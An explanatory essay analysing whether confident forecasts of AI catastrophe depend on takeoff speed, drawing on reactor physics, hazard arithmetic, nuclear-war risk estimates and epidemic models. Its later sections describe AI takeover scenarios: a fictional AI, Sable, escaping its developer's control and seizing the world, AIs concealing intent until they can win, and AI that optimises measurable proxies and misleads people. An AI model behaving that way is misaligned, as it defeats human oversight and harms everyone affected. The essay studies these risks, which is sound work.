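# Speed, irreversibility and confidence in forecasts of catastrophe

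## What a forecast of catastrophe says about speed

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute forecast near-certain human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Critics have asked whether that much confidence requires evidence that AI would improve itself very fast. In her review of the book, *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that it requires at least a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument does not depend on a fast rise.

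People who forecast the collapse of an ice sheet or the runaway growth of a population, like those who forecast catastrophe from AI, reason from processes that feed on themselves and must decide how much the speed matters if nobody can undo the result. The answer depends on exactly what they are forecasting, and in everyday language the same words can easily express several different claims.

### Feedback loops and points of no return

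A feedback loop is a process whose output strengthens its own cause. When a microphone is near its own loudspeaker, for example, it picks up a sound, the speaker plays it louder, and the louder sound reaches the microphone again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI that improves AI, uses this example to show that each trip around a loop takes time. If the microphone is 30 metres from the speaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. The growth rate of a loop therefore depends on how long each round takes, which the paper calls the generation time, and on how much each round adds. A loop that doubles its input every second grows at the same rate as one that quadruples it every two seconds.

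An outcome is irreversible when the people affected have no means of undoing it on any timescale that matters to them. If the Amazon rainforest turned into savannah, there would be no viable path back for several centuries, even if temperatures fell to their present level, according to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023). A geologist could call that change reversible, but people alive today would have no reason to. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a literature review, found that scientists use the word both for a final end and for a loss that lasts on the scale of interest; extinction is irreversible in both senses.

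The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent the outcome. It may come long before the harm. A canoeist drifting towards a waterfall passes it where the current becomes too strong to paddle against, perhaps in calm water and out of sight of the drop. *Climate change and tipping points*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, describes climate changes that can become unavoidable a millennium before they are complete. So even when harm unfolds slowly, it may already be too late to prevent it. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Disaster Risk Gateway's *Tipping Point* reproduces, describes a system past a tipping point as reorganising "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", so a change can have either property without the other.

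### Onset, pace, response time and horizon

People arguing about speed mix up four different times. All four apply to a fire in a pan of cooking oil and to a forecast about AI.

| Time | Meaning | Kitchen fire | AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The date at which the loop begins | The evening the oil ignites | The year AI starts doing most of the work of improving AI |
| Pace | How fast the loop runs once it has begun, often given as a doubling time | Seconds for the flames to double in size | Weeks or years for AI ability to double |
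| Response time | How long people take to notice the danger and act effectively against it | The time it takes to find the lid | The time it takes to detect a dangerous system, agree to stop it and succeed |
| Horizon | The date by which the event will have happened, according to the forecast | "Before the lease runs out" | "By 2035", or no date at all |

When human-level AI arrives and how quickly superintelligence follows are independent questions. One person may expect superintelligence in thirty years, within a week of human-level AI, while another may expect human-level AI next year and superintelligence a decade later. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, commits them to neither view, because it is a forecast of what follows if someone builds superintelligence, with no time horizon.

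The speed of a catastrophe matters mainly relative to the time people need to respond. A fire that doubles every minute is slow for a cook with a lid in hand, but fast for a farmhouse forty minutes from the nearest fire engine. In *Climate tipping points* (2019), Lenton, Rockström and colleagues divide the time people need to react by the time left to avoid the bad outcome. When this ratio exceeds 1, people have lost control, even if the outcome takes centuries to unfold. For the climate, they define the reaction time as the time needed to reach net zero emissions, which they put at 30 years at best, and they think the time left to prevent tipping may already be close to zero.

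Some definitions of speed leave out response time. The IPCC's *Annex VII Glossary* (2021) calls a change abrupt when it happens substantially faster than the typical changes in the system's history. This definition is useful for describing an ice sheet, but it does not establish whether anyone could respond to the change in time.

The claims "it will happen", "it will happen soon" and "it will happen fast once it starts" need different evidence, as an unpaid debt shows. Suppose a borrower repays nothing and the lender adds the interest to the balance each year, so that the next year's interest is larger. Anyone who knows that the interest rate is above zero and that the borrower never pays can predict that the debt will eventually reach ten times its original size. Predicting when also requires the exact rate and the date of the loan. The debt takes about 13 years to grow tenfold at 20% a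 year, and about 47 years at 5%. The rate alone is enough to judge whether the debt will grow fast once it starts, even if nobody has taken out the loan yet.

Everyone agrees that burning oil in a kitchen spreads within seconds, yet most kitchens never burn down. Measuring the flames more accurately would not make a fire in any particular kitchen more likely.

The debt example also illustrates the disagreement about AI. "The borrower never pays" is an assumption about how a person will behave, and it is harder to believe over 47 years than over 13, because most people find some money in 47 years. A low interest rate does not change where an unpaid debt ends up, but it makes the debt less likely to go unpaid. However, if the borrower signed away all future income on the first day, the extra 34 years do not help.

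### A chain reaction at two speeds

A nuclear reactor allows the same separation with exact numbers. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases about 2.4 neutrons on average, and some of these split further nuclei. The ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons lost, called the multiplication factor *k*, alone determines the reaction's direction. When *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, at 1 it holds steady, and above 1 it grows until something brings *k* back down.

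The pace depends on the neutron lifetime as well, the average time from a neutron's release to its loss. Nio (2025), in *Overview of Nuclear Reactor Physics and Kinetics*, a training lecture at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, works through a reactor with a lifetime of 100 microseconds and a *k* of 1.001. If every neutron came out at the instant of fission (a "prompt" neutron), the time in which power grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, would be the lifetime divided by *k* − 1:

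0.0001 s ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 s

Ten such periods fit into one second, and *e* to the tenth power is about 22,000. Unless the rising heat damped the reaction first, a reactor running at 1 megawatt would reach about 22,000 megawatts a second later, before any human operator could respond.

Power rises far more slowly in real reactors at this level, because fragments of the split nuclei release a small share of the neutrons late. For uranium-235, the share is 0.65% and the average delay is about 13 seconds. These delayed neutrons raise the average neutron lifetime to about 0.085 seconds (0.0065 × 13 seconds), some 850 times the prompt lifetime. Dividing by 0.001 as before gives a period of about 85 seconds, and BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV* (2018), a university lecture that uses slightly different data, gives 83.

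Averaging everything into one lifetime is crude. Equations that follow the neutrons and the fragments separately give a period of about 70 seconds, and Nio's fuller data, which sort the fragments into six groups by lifetime, give about 55. Power also jumps by about 18% in the first tenth of a second, before the slow climb begins. But the period is roughly a minute by every method, so the 22,000-fold rise takes between nine and fourteen minutes instead of one second. Each round of the loop still adds a tenth of a percent, but the average round takes longer. Robbins, in *Criticality and delayed neutrons*, compares more extreme cases at the same *k*. Power rises tenfold in 23 microseconds with prompt neutrons alone and a very short lifetime, but takes 140 seconds to do so with delayed neutrons. Robbins notes that this leaves time for the controls to stop the rise.

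The physicist Enrico Fermi depended on this when his team ran the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under a university sports stand in December 1942. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *k* was 1.0006 and the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before Fermi shut the pile down. He had announced beforehand that the level would keep climbing without leveling off. He needed to know only that *k* was above 1 to make that forecast, but to run the experiment safely he also needed, among other things, a working control rod and the knowledge that delayed neutrons stop holding back the reaction once *k* passes about 1.0065. Beyond that value, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves, and in Nio's lecture a *k* of about 1.0075 brings the period back to a tenth of a second.

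An increase in *k* of less than 1% can therefore shorten the period from a minute to one too short for any operator to handle. The supplement also describes how the 1942 experiment could have gone wrong if an unknown physical effect had pushed *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 faster than a person could dump in the emergency cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Half an hour of slow doubling beforehand would have given no protection. A loop's past pace is a guide to its later pace only while the conditions that set it stay the same, and Fermi had a theory he could use to predict when they would change.

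### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and discontinuity

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes, but there is no agreed dividing line. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI repeatedly improves its own ability to improve AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes a passage from Good that, like Fermi's announcement, concerns the direction of change and gives no timescale.

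Later writers have often made speed part of the definition of an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reserves the term for a loop that makes AI progress very fast. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, requires "fast, consistent returns" on a machine's work on improving itself. Under such definitions a slow intelligence explosion is a contradiction, so the question of how fast AI would improve, which depends on evidence, can be mistaken for a question about wording. The Forethought paper also describes a gradual version. Training a new model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years. If the loop has to include building factories, it could start at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and only later reach doubling times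 of months or less.

A discontinuity is a jump in ability much larger than earlier trends would predict, so progress can be fast without being discontinuous. An ability that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but someone who plotted the first few months could predict the rest. An ability that has grown by 10% a year and then triples overnight has made a discontinuous jump, though the total gain is small. Collier relies on this difference when she allows that progress might be "relatively fast and continuous" but still expects people to get more than one attempt at controlling the result.

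### What counts as a confident forecast

In this dispute, a confident forecast of catastrophe gives the outcome a probability of about 90% or more, though many people would find a far lower number alarming. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of the book, said that Yudkowsky and Soares were not arguing for a "10% chance of ruin" and that he was not arguing against one. He added that someone could consistently put the risk at 10% and still think a global moratorium is the only workable way to lower it, although he knew of nobody who did.

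The case for acting therefore needs different support from the case for confidence. Lenton and colleagues follow insurers in defining risk as probability times damage, and by that measure a modest chance of an enormous loss can be an emergency. To establish a 10% risk, a forecaster has to show that at least one route to disaster is reasonably likely, but a forecaster who gives 90% has to show that all the ways of avoiding disaster have a combined probability of only 10%. For a forecast that begins with someone building superintelligence, these include the system turning out to be harmless and people noticing the danger and stopping it in time. If the chance of a timely and effective response were 20%, a 90% forecast would be too high, however strong the rest of the argument. A very fast loop, or a point of no return that comes before anyone sees the danger, would be a reason to put that chance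 lower.

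## How speed and irreversibility enter a probability

Irreversibility lets small yearly risks add up, although it does not make a catastrophe more likely in any one year. Suppose floods have a 1% chance each year of washing away a town's only bridge, and the town needs ten years on average to build a new one. A bridge then stands for about 100 years on average and is missing for 10, so over many centuries the town is without a bridge about 9% of the time. If the town cannot rebuild, the first flood that destroys the bridge leaves the town without one for good, and as long as the risk stays at 1% a year, that flood will come sooner or later.

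### Small risks over a long time

An event's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the chance that the event happens by time *T* is

1 − exp(−*hT*)

where exp(−*x*) means *e* raised to the power −*x*. A hazard of 1% a year gives a 63% chance within a century and more than 99.99% within a millennium. Multiplying year by year gives nearly the same answer: the chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.37, which leaves 63% for the event.

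When the hazard changes over time, the formula still works with the sum of the yearly hazards in place of *hT*. Four hazards that all start at 1% a year then give very different totals.

| How the hazard changes | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 1,000 years | Chance of ever happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| It falls ever more slowly: to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 | 42% | 78% | 100% |
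| It falls by a factor of *e* every 50 years | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| It falls by a fifth every year | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the third row the hazard adds up to 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 over all future time, and 1 − exp(−0.5) is about 39%. The total levels off even though the yearly risk never reaches zero. An event is certain to happen eventually only if the summed hazard grows without limit, as it does in the second row. The chance in that row takes about 500,000 years to reach 99%, so a correct forecast that an event is certain can give almost no information about the next few centuries.

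Uncertainty about the hazard rate also lowers the long-run probability of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks a constant hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The average is 1%, but the chance of catastrophe within a century is about 47%, compared with 63% if the hazard were known to be 1%. Within a millennium, it is about 82% rather than over 99.99%. Nearly all the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe comes from the possibility that the hazard is 0.1%. Anyone who is almost certain of an eventual catastrophe must therefore have ruled out a low hazard as well as a falling one.

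The hazard rate measures how likely a catastrophe is to begin in a given period, and nothing in this arithmetic depends on how fast it then unfolds. A nuclear war, for example, could be over in an afternoon but not start for centuries.

### Nuclear war as a statistical certainty

Forecasters have applied this reasoning to nuclear war for some seventy years. The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow gave the best-known version in 1960. He argued in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that if enough states make enough nuclear weapons, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. He described two futures. In the first, governments restricted nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, and accepted a limited risk. In the second, which he called "the certainty", there was no agreement, the arms race accelerated, China and several other states had bombs within six years,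 and some of the bombs went off within ten years at most.

Snow's statistical argument supports "some day" much better than "within ten years". A 99% chance within ten years requires about a 37% chance of an explosion each year, and he gave no evidence for that figure. No bomb went off in war or by accident in the decade that followed. However, his forecast was conditional, and the condition was only partly met. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, but the arms race continued, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. That record counts against Snow's confidence, but it doesn't show what would have happened without any agreement.

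The philosopher Bertrand Russell had reached a similar view by 1957, when he called nuclear war a statistical near-certainty, according to *From Protest to Survival*, a pair of lectures from some thirty years later. In *Civil disobedience*, Russell (1961) quoted Snow's forecast alongside that of the defence expert Oskar Morgenstern, who thought a thermonuclear war significantly more likely than not. Russell's own evidence included false alarms in which observers had mistaken flights of geese for Russian missiles repeatedly, and the moon at least once. Such incidents are good evidence that the hazard was above zero, but they do not show how large it was.

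*From Protest to Survival* acknowledged that the war Russell forecast had not come in thirty years, but predicted that it probably would in the next thirty unless the world found some dramatic way out. Those thirty years have also passed without it. The lectures also credited an alert public with preventing the use of nuclear weapons. If that is right, campaigners like Russell helped to lower the hazard they had assumed would stay high.

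In the 1980s, the cryptographer Martin Hellman used Russian roulette to argue that lowering a repeated risk delays a catastrophe without making it any less inevitable. In Hellman's *Nuclear War*, a player repeatedly spins the cylinder of a revolver with one loaded chamber, puts the gun to his head and pulls the trigger. With six chambers instead of two, he can expect to live three times as long. With 600 chambers and one game a day, he has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and may last for years, but his death is still inevitable. Hellman concluded that halving the world's 50,000 nuclear weapons would not make nuclear war any less inevitable either.

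Hellman is right about a single cut, after which the hazard stays at its new level, but repeated cuts have a different effect. If a yearly risk of 1% halved every year, the total risk for all time would be only about 2%. The yearly risk would still never reach zero, which is the abolitionists' argument as described in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). The same essay quotes Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb, who calculated the 5% total in the last row of the table. Hellman's own remedy was to abandon what he called the mentality of war. That would lower the hazard permanently, so even he thought war inevitable only if people carried on as before.

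### Hellman's estimate and the reply that hazards change

Hellman later tried to measure the hazard in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which was difficult because there was no nuclear war in the 66 years from 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. He compares those years to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails, though some teetered on the edge before they fell. Such near misses carry information that a count of wars leaves out. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him down.

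Hellman estimates from the historical record that the risk of a major nuclear war is roughly 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. Over that range, a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years would have a 25% to 92% chance of experiencing one. He considers 10% a year too high because the world has survived so long. At that rate, the chance of 66 years without such a war is about one in a thousand. The record is much less useful for distinguishing between low rates. The chance of 66 years without a war is about 52% at 1% a year and 94% at 0.1%, so the record slightly favours the lower rate.

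Hellman uses the frequency of major crises to rule out 0.1%. One major crisis in 66 years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous each crisis is. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. If each of the fifteen crises carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would be over 99%, but with Bundy's figure it would be 14%.

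Hellman assumes a constant hazard because nobody knows when the next dangerous period will come, although he knows the real hazard has varied. He estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis contained more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he says he is estimating the risk only over the next year, because major events would change it over longer periods. The lifetime figures therefore apply a one-year estimate to 85 years.

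The Strategist's essay objects to this step. It argues that coin tosses are independent, but human decisions are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds of the next. On this view, war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. The essay grants that the coin model might fit purely accidental war, the part of the risk that Russell's geese illustrate.

The yearly risk can also rise. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), Hellman writes that the world pulled the trigger in a game of nuclear roulette about once every fifteen years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and every year during the war. The physicist David Gross now puts the yearly risk of nuclear war at 2%, double an earlier estimate of 1%, and told Ghose, in *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, that this leaves about 35 years. Scientific American's *Why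 game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* correctly presents that figure as the half-life, the time by which the chance of war reaches 50%. The average wait would be 50 years. Even if the risk stays at 2%, the chance of getting through 50 years without nuclear war is 37%, which is not "very small" as Ghose's title claims. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* gives about 0.38% a year for those two countries, which would mean an 83% chance of getting through the same 50 years without one.

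Irreversibility alone cannot make nuclear war nearly certain, because the estimates differ so widely and the hazard can rise or fall. A forecaster who calls it nearly certain also needs a reason to think that people will fail to keep the hazard falling.

### An outcome that does not depend on pace

For some processes that have already begun, pace makes no difference to the result. In a simple model of an epidemic, each case infects *R*₀ other people on average while nobody is immune. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, satisfies

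*z* = 1 − exp(−*R*₀*z*)

The equation for the final size of an epidemic has the same form as the hazard formula. If a share *z* of the population is infected over the whole epidemic, and each infected person exposes *R*₀ others at random, then the average person is exposed *R*₀*z* times. The chance of escaping every exposure is exp(−*R*₀*z*), so *z* = 1 − exp(−*R*₀*z*). The solution is about 18% at *R*₀ = 1.1, 80% at *R*₀ = 2 and 94% at *R*₀ = 3.

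Time does not appear in the equation. Suppose the disease starts with one case in a city of a million and *R*₀ is 2. About half the residents have caught it by the nineteenth generation of infections. That is about three months after the first case if a generation takes five days, and 95 years if it takes five years. Either way, the epidemic ends after infecting about 80% of residents. (The model ignores births and deaths, which would change the population over 95 years.) As in the reactor, one number determines the result (here *R*₀) and another determines the pace (the generation time).

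Suppose that scientists produce a fully effective vaccine one year after the first case, and the city gives it to everyone at once. The five-day disease has had 73 generations by then, so the vaccine arrives after the epidemic is over and 80% of the city has been ill. The five-year disease has, on average, not yet passed from the first patient to anyone else, and almost the whole city escapes. The outcomes differ this much even though *R*₀ and the response are the same.

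Slowing a disease therefore helps only if people use the time. If the city doubles the generation time but *R*₀ stays at 2 and no vaccine comes, 80% of the residents still fall ill, just later. A forecaster who says that speed does not change the outcome is also claiming that people will not respond, or that no response would work however long they had.

### A race between catastrophe and response

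When a response is possible, the question becomes which arrives first. The simplest model gives both the catastrophe and an effective response a constant hazard rate. If the mean time to catastrophe is *m*_c and the mean time to a response is *m*_r, their hazard rates are 1/*m*_c and 1/*m*_r. Whenever one of them finally happens, the chance that it is the catastrophe is that event's share of the combined rate, which simplifies to

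*m*_r ÷ (*m*_c + *m*_r)

If catastrophe takes 10 years on average and a response takes 5, catastrophe comes first 5 times in 15, or 33% of the time. If both happen ten times faster, catastrophe takes 1 year on average and a response takes 6 months, but the chance is still 33%. Speeding up both equally leaves the chance unchanged for any pattern of waiting times, because it is equivalent to changing the unit of time. If only the catastrophe speeds up tenfold, its chance of coming first rises to 83%. Evidence that a dangerous process is fast is therefore incomplete without evidence about how fast people can respond, especially where the same technology would speed up both.

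The time to catastrophe in this formula has to be measured to the point of no return, because a response after that point is too late even if the harm has not yet occurred. If both times are fixed, Lenton and colleagues' rule that people lose control once the ratio of reaction time to time left exceeds 1 is exact. In the race with constant hazard rates, a ratio of 1 means only a 50% chance of catastrophe, and a 90% chance requires a response that takes, on average, nine times as long as the catastrophe.

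The probability that the catastrophe comes before the response depends heavily on how unpredictable the two times are. Under constant hazard rates, either event could happen tomorrow, so the slower one often comes first by chance. If each event instead requires ten steps in a row, each with its own constant hazard rate, fast and slow steps tend to offset each other and the total times become more predictable. When the response takes twice as long as the catastrophe on average, the catastrophe then comes first about 94% of the time, compared with 67% when each event takes a single step. When the response takes half as long, the catastrophe comes first about 6% of the time, compared with 33%. A modest difference in speed can therefore support a confident forecast, provided that the forecaster knows both times fairly well.

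It might also be that no response would work, however fast it came. Gross said of nuclear weapons, "We made them; we can stop them", but a forecaster might doubt that people could stop some other danger. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no response could work, and that otherwise the outcome depends on whether the catastrophe or the response comes first. With mean times of 10 years for the catastrophe and 5 for the response, the total chance of catastrophe is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.33, or 93%. Making the catastrophe ten times faster raises it only to 98%. For someone who is sure that a response could work, the same change raises the chance from 33% to 83%.

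### How much evidence about pace can change a forecast

Anyone unsure whether a feedback loop will be fast or slow can consider the two cases separately and weight them by their probabilities. Writing C for catastrophe, and P(C | fast) for the probability of catastrophe if the loop is fast, the total is

P(C) = P(fast) × P(C | fast) + P(slow) × P(C | slow)

Suppose a forecaster gives a fast loop a 30% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if the loop is fast and 20% if it is slow. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, or 41%. If new measurements lead the forecaster to raise the chance of a fast loop to 60%, the overall chance rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, or 62%. Every 10 percentage points added to the chance of a fast loop add 7 to the chance of catastrophe, because the two conditional probabilities differ by 70 points. If they were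 equal, no measurement of pace could change the forecast.

The same formula sets a limit on what a confident forecaster can consistently believe. Suppose someone is 95% sure of catastrophe but only 30% sure that the loop will be fast. Even if a fast loop made catastrophe certain, the fast case could contribute at most 30 points of the 95. The other 65 must come from the slow case, which has a probability of 70%, so

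P(C | slow) ≥ 0.65 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.93

This forecaster must think catastrophe about 93% likely even if the loop turns out to be slow. The required probability falls as confidence in a fast loop grows.

| Chance of a fast loop | Lowest possible chance of catastrophe in the slow case, for a 90% forecast | The same for a 95% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 94% |
| 30% | 86% | 93% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
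| 70% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 0% | 50% |

There are two ways to support a 95% forecast. One is to show that the loop will almost certainly be fast and that a fast loop is almost certainly fatal. The other is to show that a slow loop is nearly as dangerous as a fast one. Someone who makes the second argument can consistently say that speed hardly matters, because learning that the loop would certainly be slow would lower their forecast only to about 93%. A critic would lower that forecast far more by showing how people could survive a slow loop than by showing that the loop will be slow.

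The same evidence can affect several of these numbers. Measurements showing that AI improves slowly because people still have to run every important experiment would make a slow loop more likely. They would also lower the chance of catastrophe in the slow case, because they would suggest that people could stop the process by refusing to run the experiments. The estimates also depend on what "fast" means. If it means a given doubling time, researchers can measure it from the loop alone, but if it means "too fast for anyone to respond", a fast loop is dangerous almost by definition, and estimating its probability requires evidence about governments and companies as well as AI.

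If a race with constant hazard rates decided the slow case, the 93% figure would require an effective response to take about thirteen times as long, on average, as the catastrophe, which is itself slow. A forecaster who finds that implausible needs another reason why extra time would not help, such as a point of no return that comes early and without warning, or a danger that people could not stop even if they saw it coming.

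## The view that irreversibility is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that surpasses humanity would take control and never give it back, however long AI took to reach that point. Other writers expect people to hand over work and decisions to AI gradually, without any seizure of power, until they can no longer take them back. Both groups treat the loss of control as permanent and speed as a minor cause of it, so both need to explain why people would fail to stop even a slow process.

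### The steps of the takeover argument

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their forecast requires AIs to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They say it doesn't matter much "whether that happens quickly or slowly". They think it "decently likely" that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed, but their forecast doesn't depend on this.

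Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, checks this claim against the book's individual steps. Harms, who works at MIRI, was replying to Collier's review and used a summary of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. These are the steps that lead to extinction, without the policy proposals that follow them in Wildeford's list:

| Step | Reason for it | Role of pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI eventually surpasses people at everything | Machines have advantages in speed and memory, and chess and Go programs did not stop at human level | None, since "eventually" gives no date |
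| Developers cannot reliably give an AI human values | They grow AI systems through training and do not understand the minds that result | Not mentioned, though a slow rise would leave more time to learn |
| AIs trained to be competent develop goals of their own | The goals are a side effect of training, and intelligence does not bring human values with it | None |
| Nearly any such AI wants power | Survival and resources help with almost any goal, and people might compete for resources or switch the AI off | None |
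| People get only one chance to get the values right | A failure on the first try would be catastrophic | Disputed, because Collier thinks gradual progress would allow several tries |
| Extinction is nearly certain | The earlier steps combine to produce it | Only through the earlier steps |

Harms concludes that the core argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion. To Harms, the first four steps seem to hold at any takeoff speed. The second is a partial exception, because people who cannot give an AI reliable values today might learn how before AI becomes dangerous. Harms answers that AI minds would still be alien and opaque.

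This exception matters because the second step describes what researchers know now. Their present ignorance would be enough to make the step true if AI overtook people next year, but if that took forty years, the step would be true only if they remained ignorant the whole time. Harms's conclusion is also milder than the book's. Harms calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if AI advances slowly, but the most likely outcome could still have a probability well under 90%. Harms adds that some people at MIRI, Harms included, are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

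A step can depend on speed without mentioning it. A burglary plan might list everything from picking the lock to loading the van without giving any times, but the burglars are much more likely to succeed if the job takes five minutes than if it takes five hours.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a confident forecast without a timetable by separating easy calls from hard ones. They argue that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not. Quirk quotes their main examples, from the introduction to their book, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Anyone can predict that a lottery player will lose, even though nobody can predict which numbers the player will pick or which will come up. An ice cube will certainly have melted after ten minutes in hot water, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be.

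They apply the same distinction to AI. In their view, it is easy to predict that extinction would follow if someone built superintelligence, but hard to predict when or how. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, gives a wide range for when AI might become more capable than any human. MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out such AI within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

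The book includes a fictional account of how AI might cause human extinction. In *Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the account is not a prediction. Each turn in the plot may be plausible, but the whole sequence is very unlikely. If a story has ten turns and each has a 70% chance of going as written, the chance of the full story is about 3%. The ending can still be far more likely than the story if many other stories end the same way.

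That reasoning is sound, and it also applies to the epidemic model, which predicts the share of people who fall ill without predicting who infects whom. But such predictions are easy only under certain conditions. The ice cube melts because the water is hot and nobody moves the glass to a freezer. Within ten minutes, probably nobody will. If the ice were in a well-insulated flask and took a week to melt, someone might well move it, and a forecaster would have to consider that possibility as well as the physics.

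The lottery is an easy call because the player knows how many combinations lose. The corresponding claim about AI is that an AI could have a vast range of goals and that very few of them leave room for people. But developers do not draw goals at random. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers how often training would produce AI that seeks influence for itself, and answers that he doesn't know. He shares Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that many different goals would make influence useful, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. He also sees a reason for hope in the fact that training changes a system gradually, because the system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and less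 likely that it would appear almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent it, which is close to what an easy call would require.

### A takeover without an intelligence explosion

In the book's extinction story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable and sets it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to escape the company's control and eventually takes over the world. It considers making itself much smarter but holds off, because it has not solved its own alignment problem and cannot be sure that a smarter version would keep its goals. According to Harms, nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until Sable already controls the planet, and the authors wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't need one.

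If an AI that cannot improve itself much could defeat humanity, one that could improve itself quickly would presumably find it easier. Leaving out the explosion therefore makes the story a harder test of their view. But a single story can only show that such a path exists, while a near-certain forecast requires almost all paths without an explosion to end in humanity's defeat. The story also moves fairly fast, since Sable's plan takes months rather than decades.

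The book also sketches some other paths. Galvanic might alert the government, and the side of caution might win the argument, until foreign spies stole a copy of the AI and more reckless people ran it. Or thousands of superhuman AIs around the world might wait until a change of strategy would succeed militarily. Both variations are meant to rule out a way for people to save themselves, the first because a single careless group undoes everyone else's caution, and the second because the AIs give no sign of danger until it is too late.

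For Yudkowsky and Soares, speed matters only because it shortens the time left to act. They think AI may cross thresholds, points at which a small increase in ability has very large effects, as when a reactor's multiplication factor passes 1. Their main evidence is the human brain, which has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. It grew to that size in small steps, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Nobody knows which change made the difference or whether AI is close to a similar one. Anyone who waits until AI is slightly better than people at everything may therefore have very little time left.

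They add that even smooth exponential growth leaves little time, using the example of bacteria in a dish. If bacteria that double every hour fill a dish after 40 hours, they cover less than a thousandth of it at hour 30. Someone who first notices them at that point has already lost three quarters of the time. That fraction would be the same if the bacteria doubled every year, but the last ten doublings would take ten years instead of ten hours.

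Urging people to act soon is consistent with holding that speed does not affect the outcome, because the action in question is a worldwide halt before anyone builds superintelligence. Slow progress could make a halt more likely, and if a halt held, the condition in the book's title would never be met. Speed can therefore affect whether someone builds superintelligence, but it has much less effect on what happens if someone does. The book's supplement also makes the broader claim that AI is "on track to kill us all", and for that claim, extra time to agree on a halt matters a great deal.

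### Christiano's slow catastrophe

The view that people could lose control without a takeover goes back to Christiano's essay. He thought failure would probably not look like the usual picture, in which a powerful AI surprises its creators and quickly overwhelms everyone, and he described two other ways it could happen.

He called one of them "going out with a whimper". AI learns by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI becomes more powerful, the gap between its performance on easily measured goals and on other goals widens. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers, police forces create a false sense of security, and investors grow richer on paper while advisers mislead them about what their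 money achieves.

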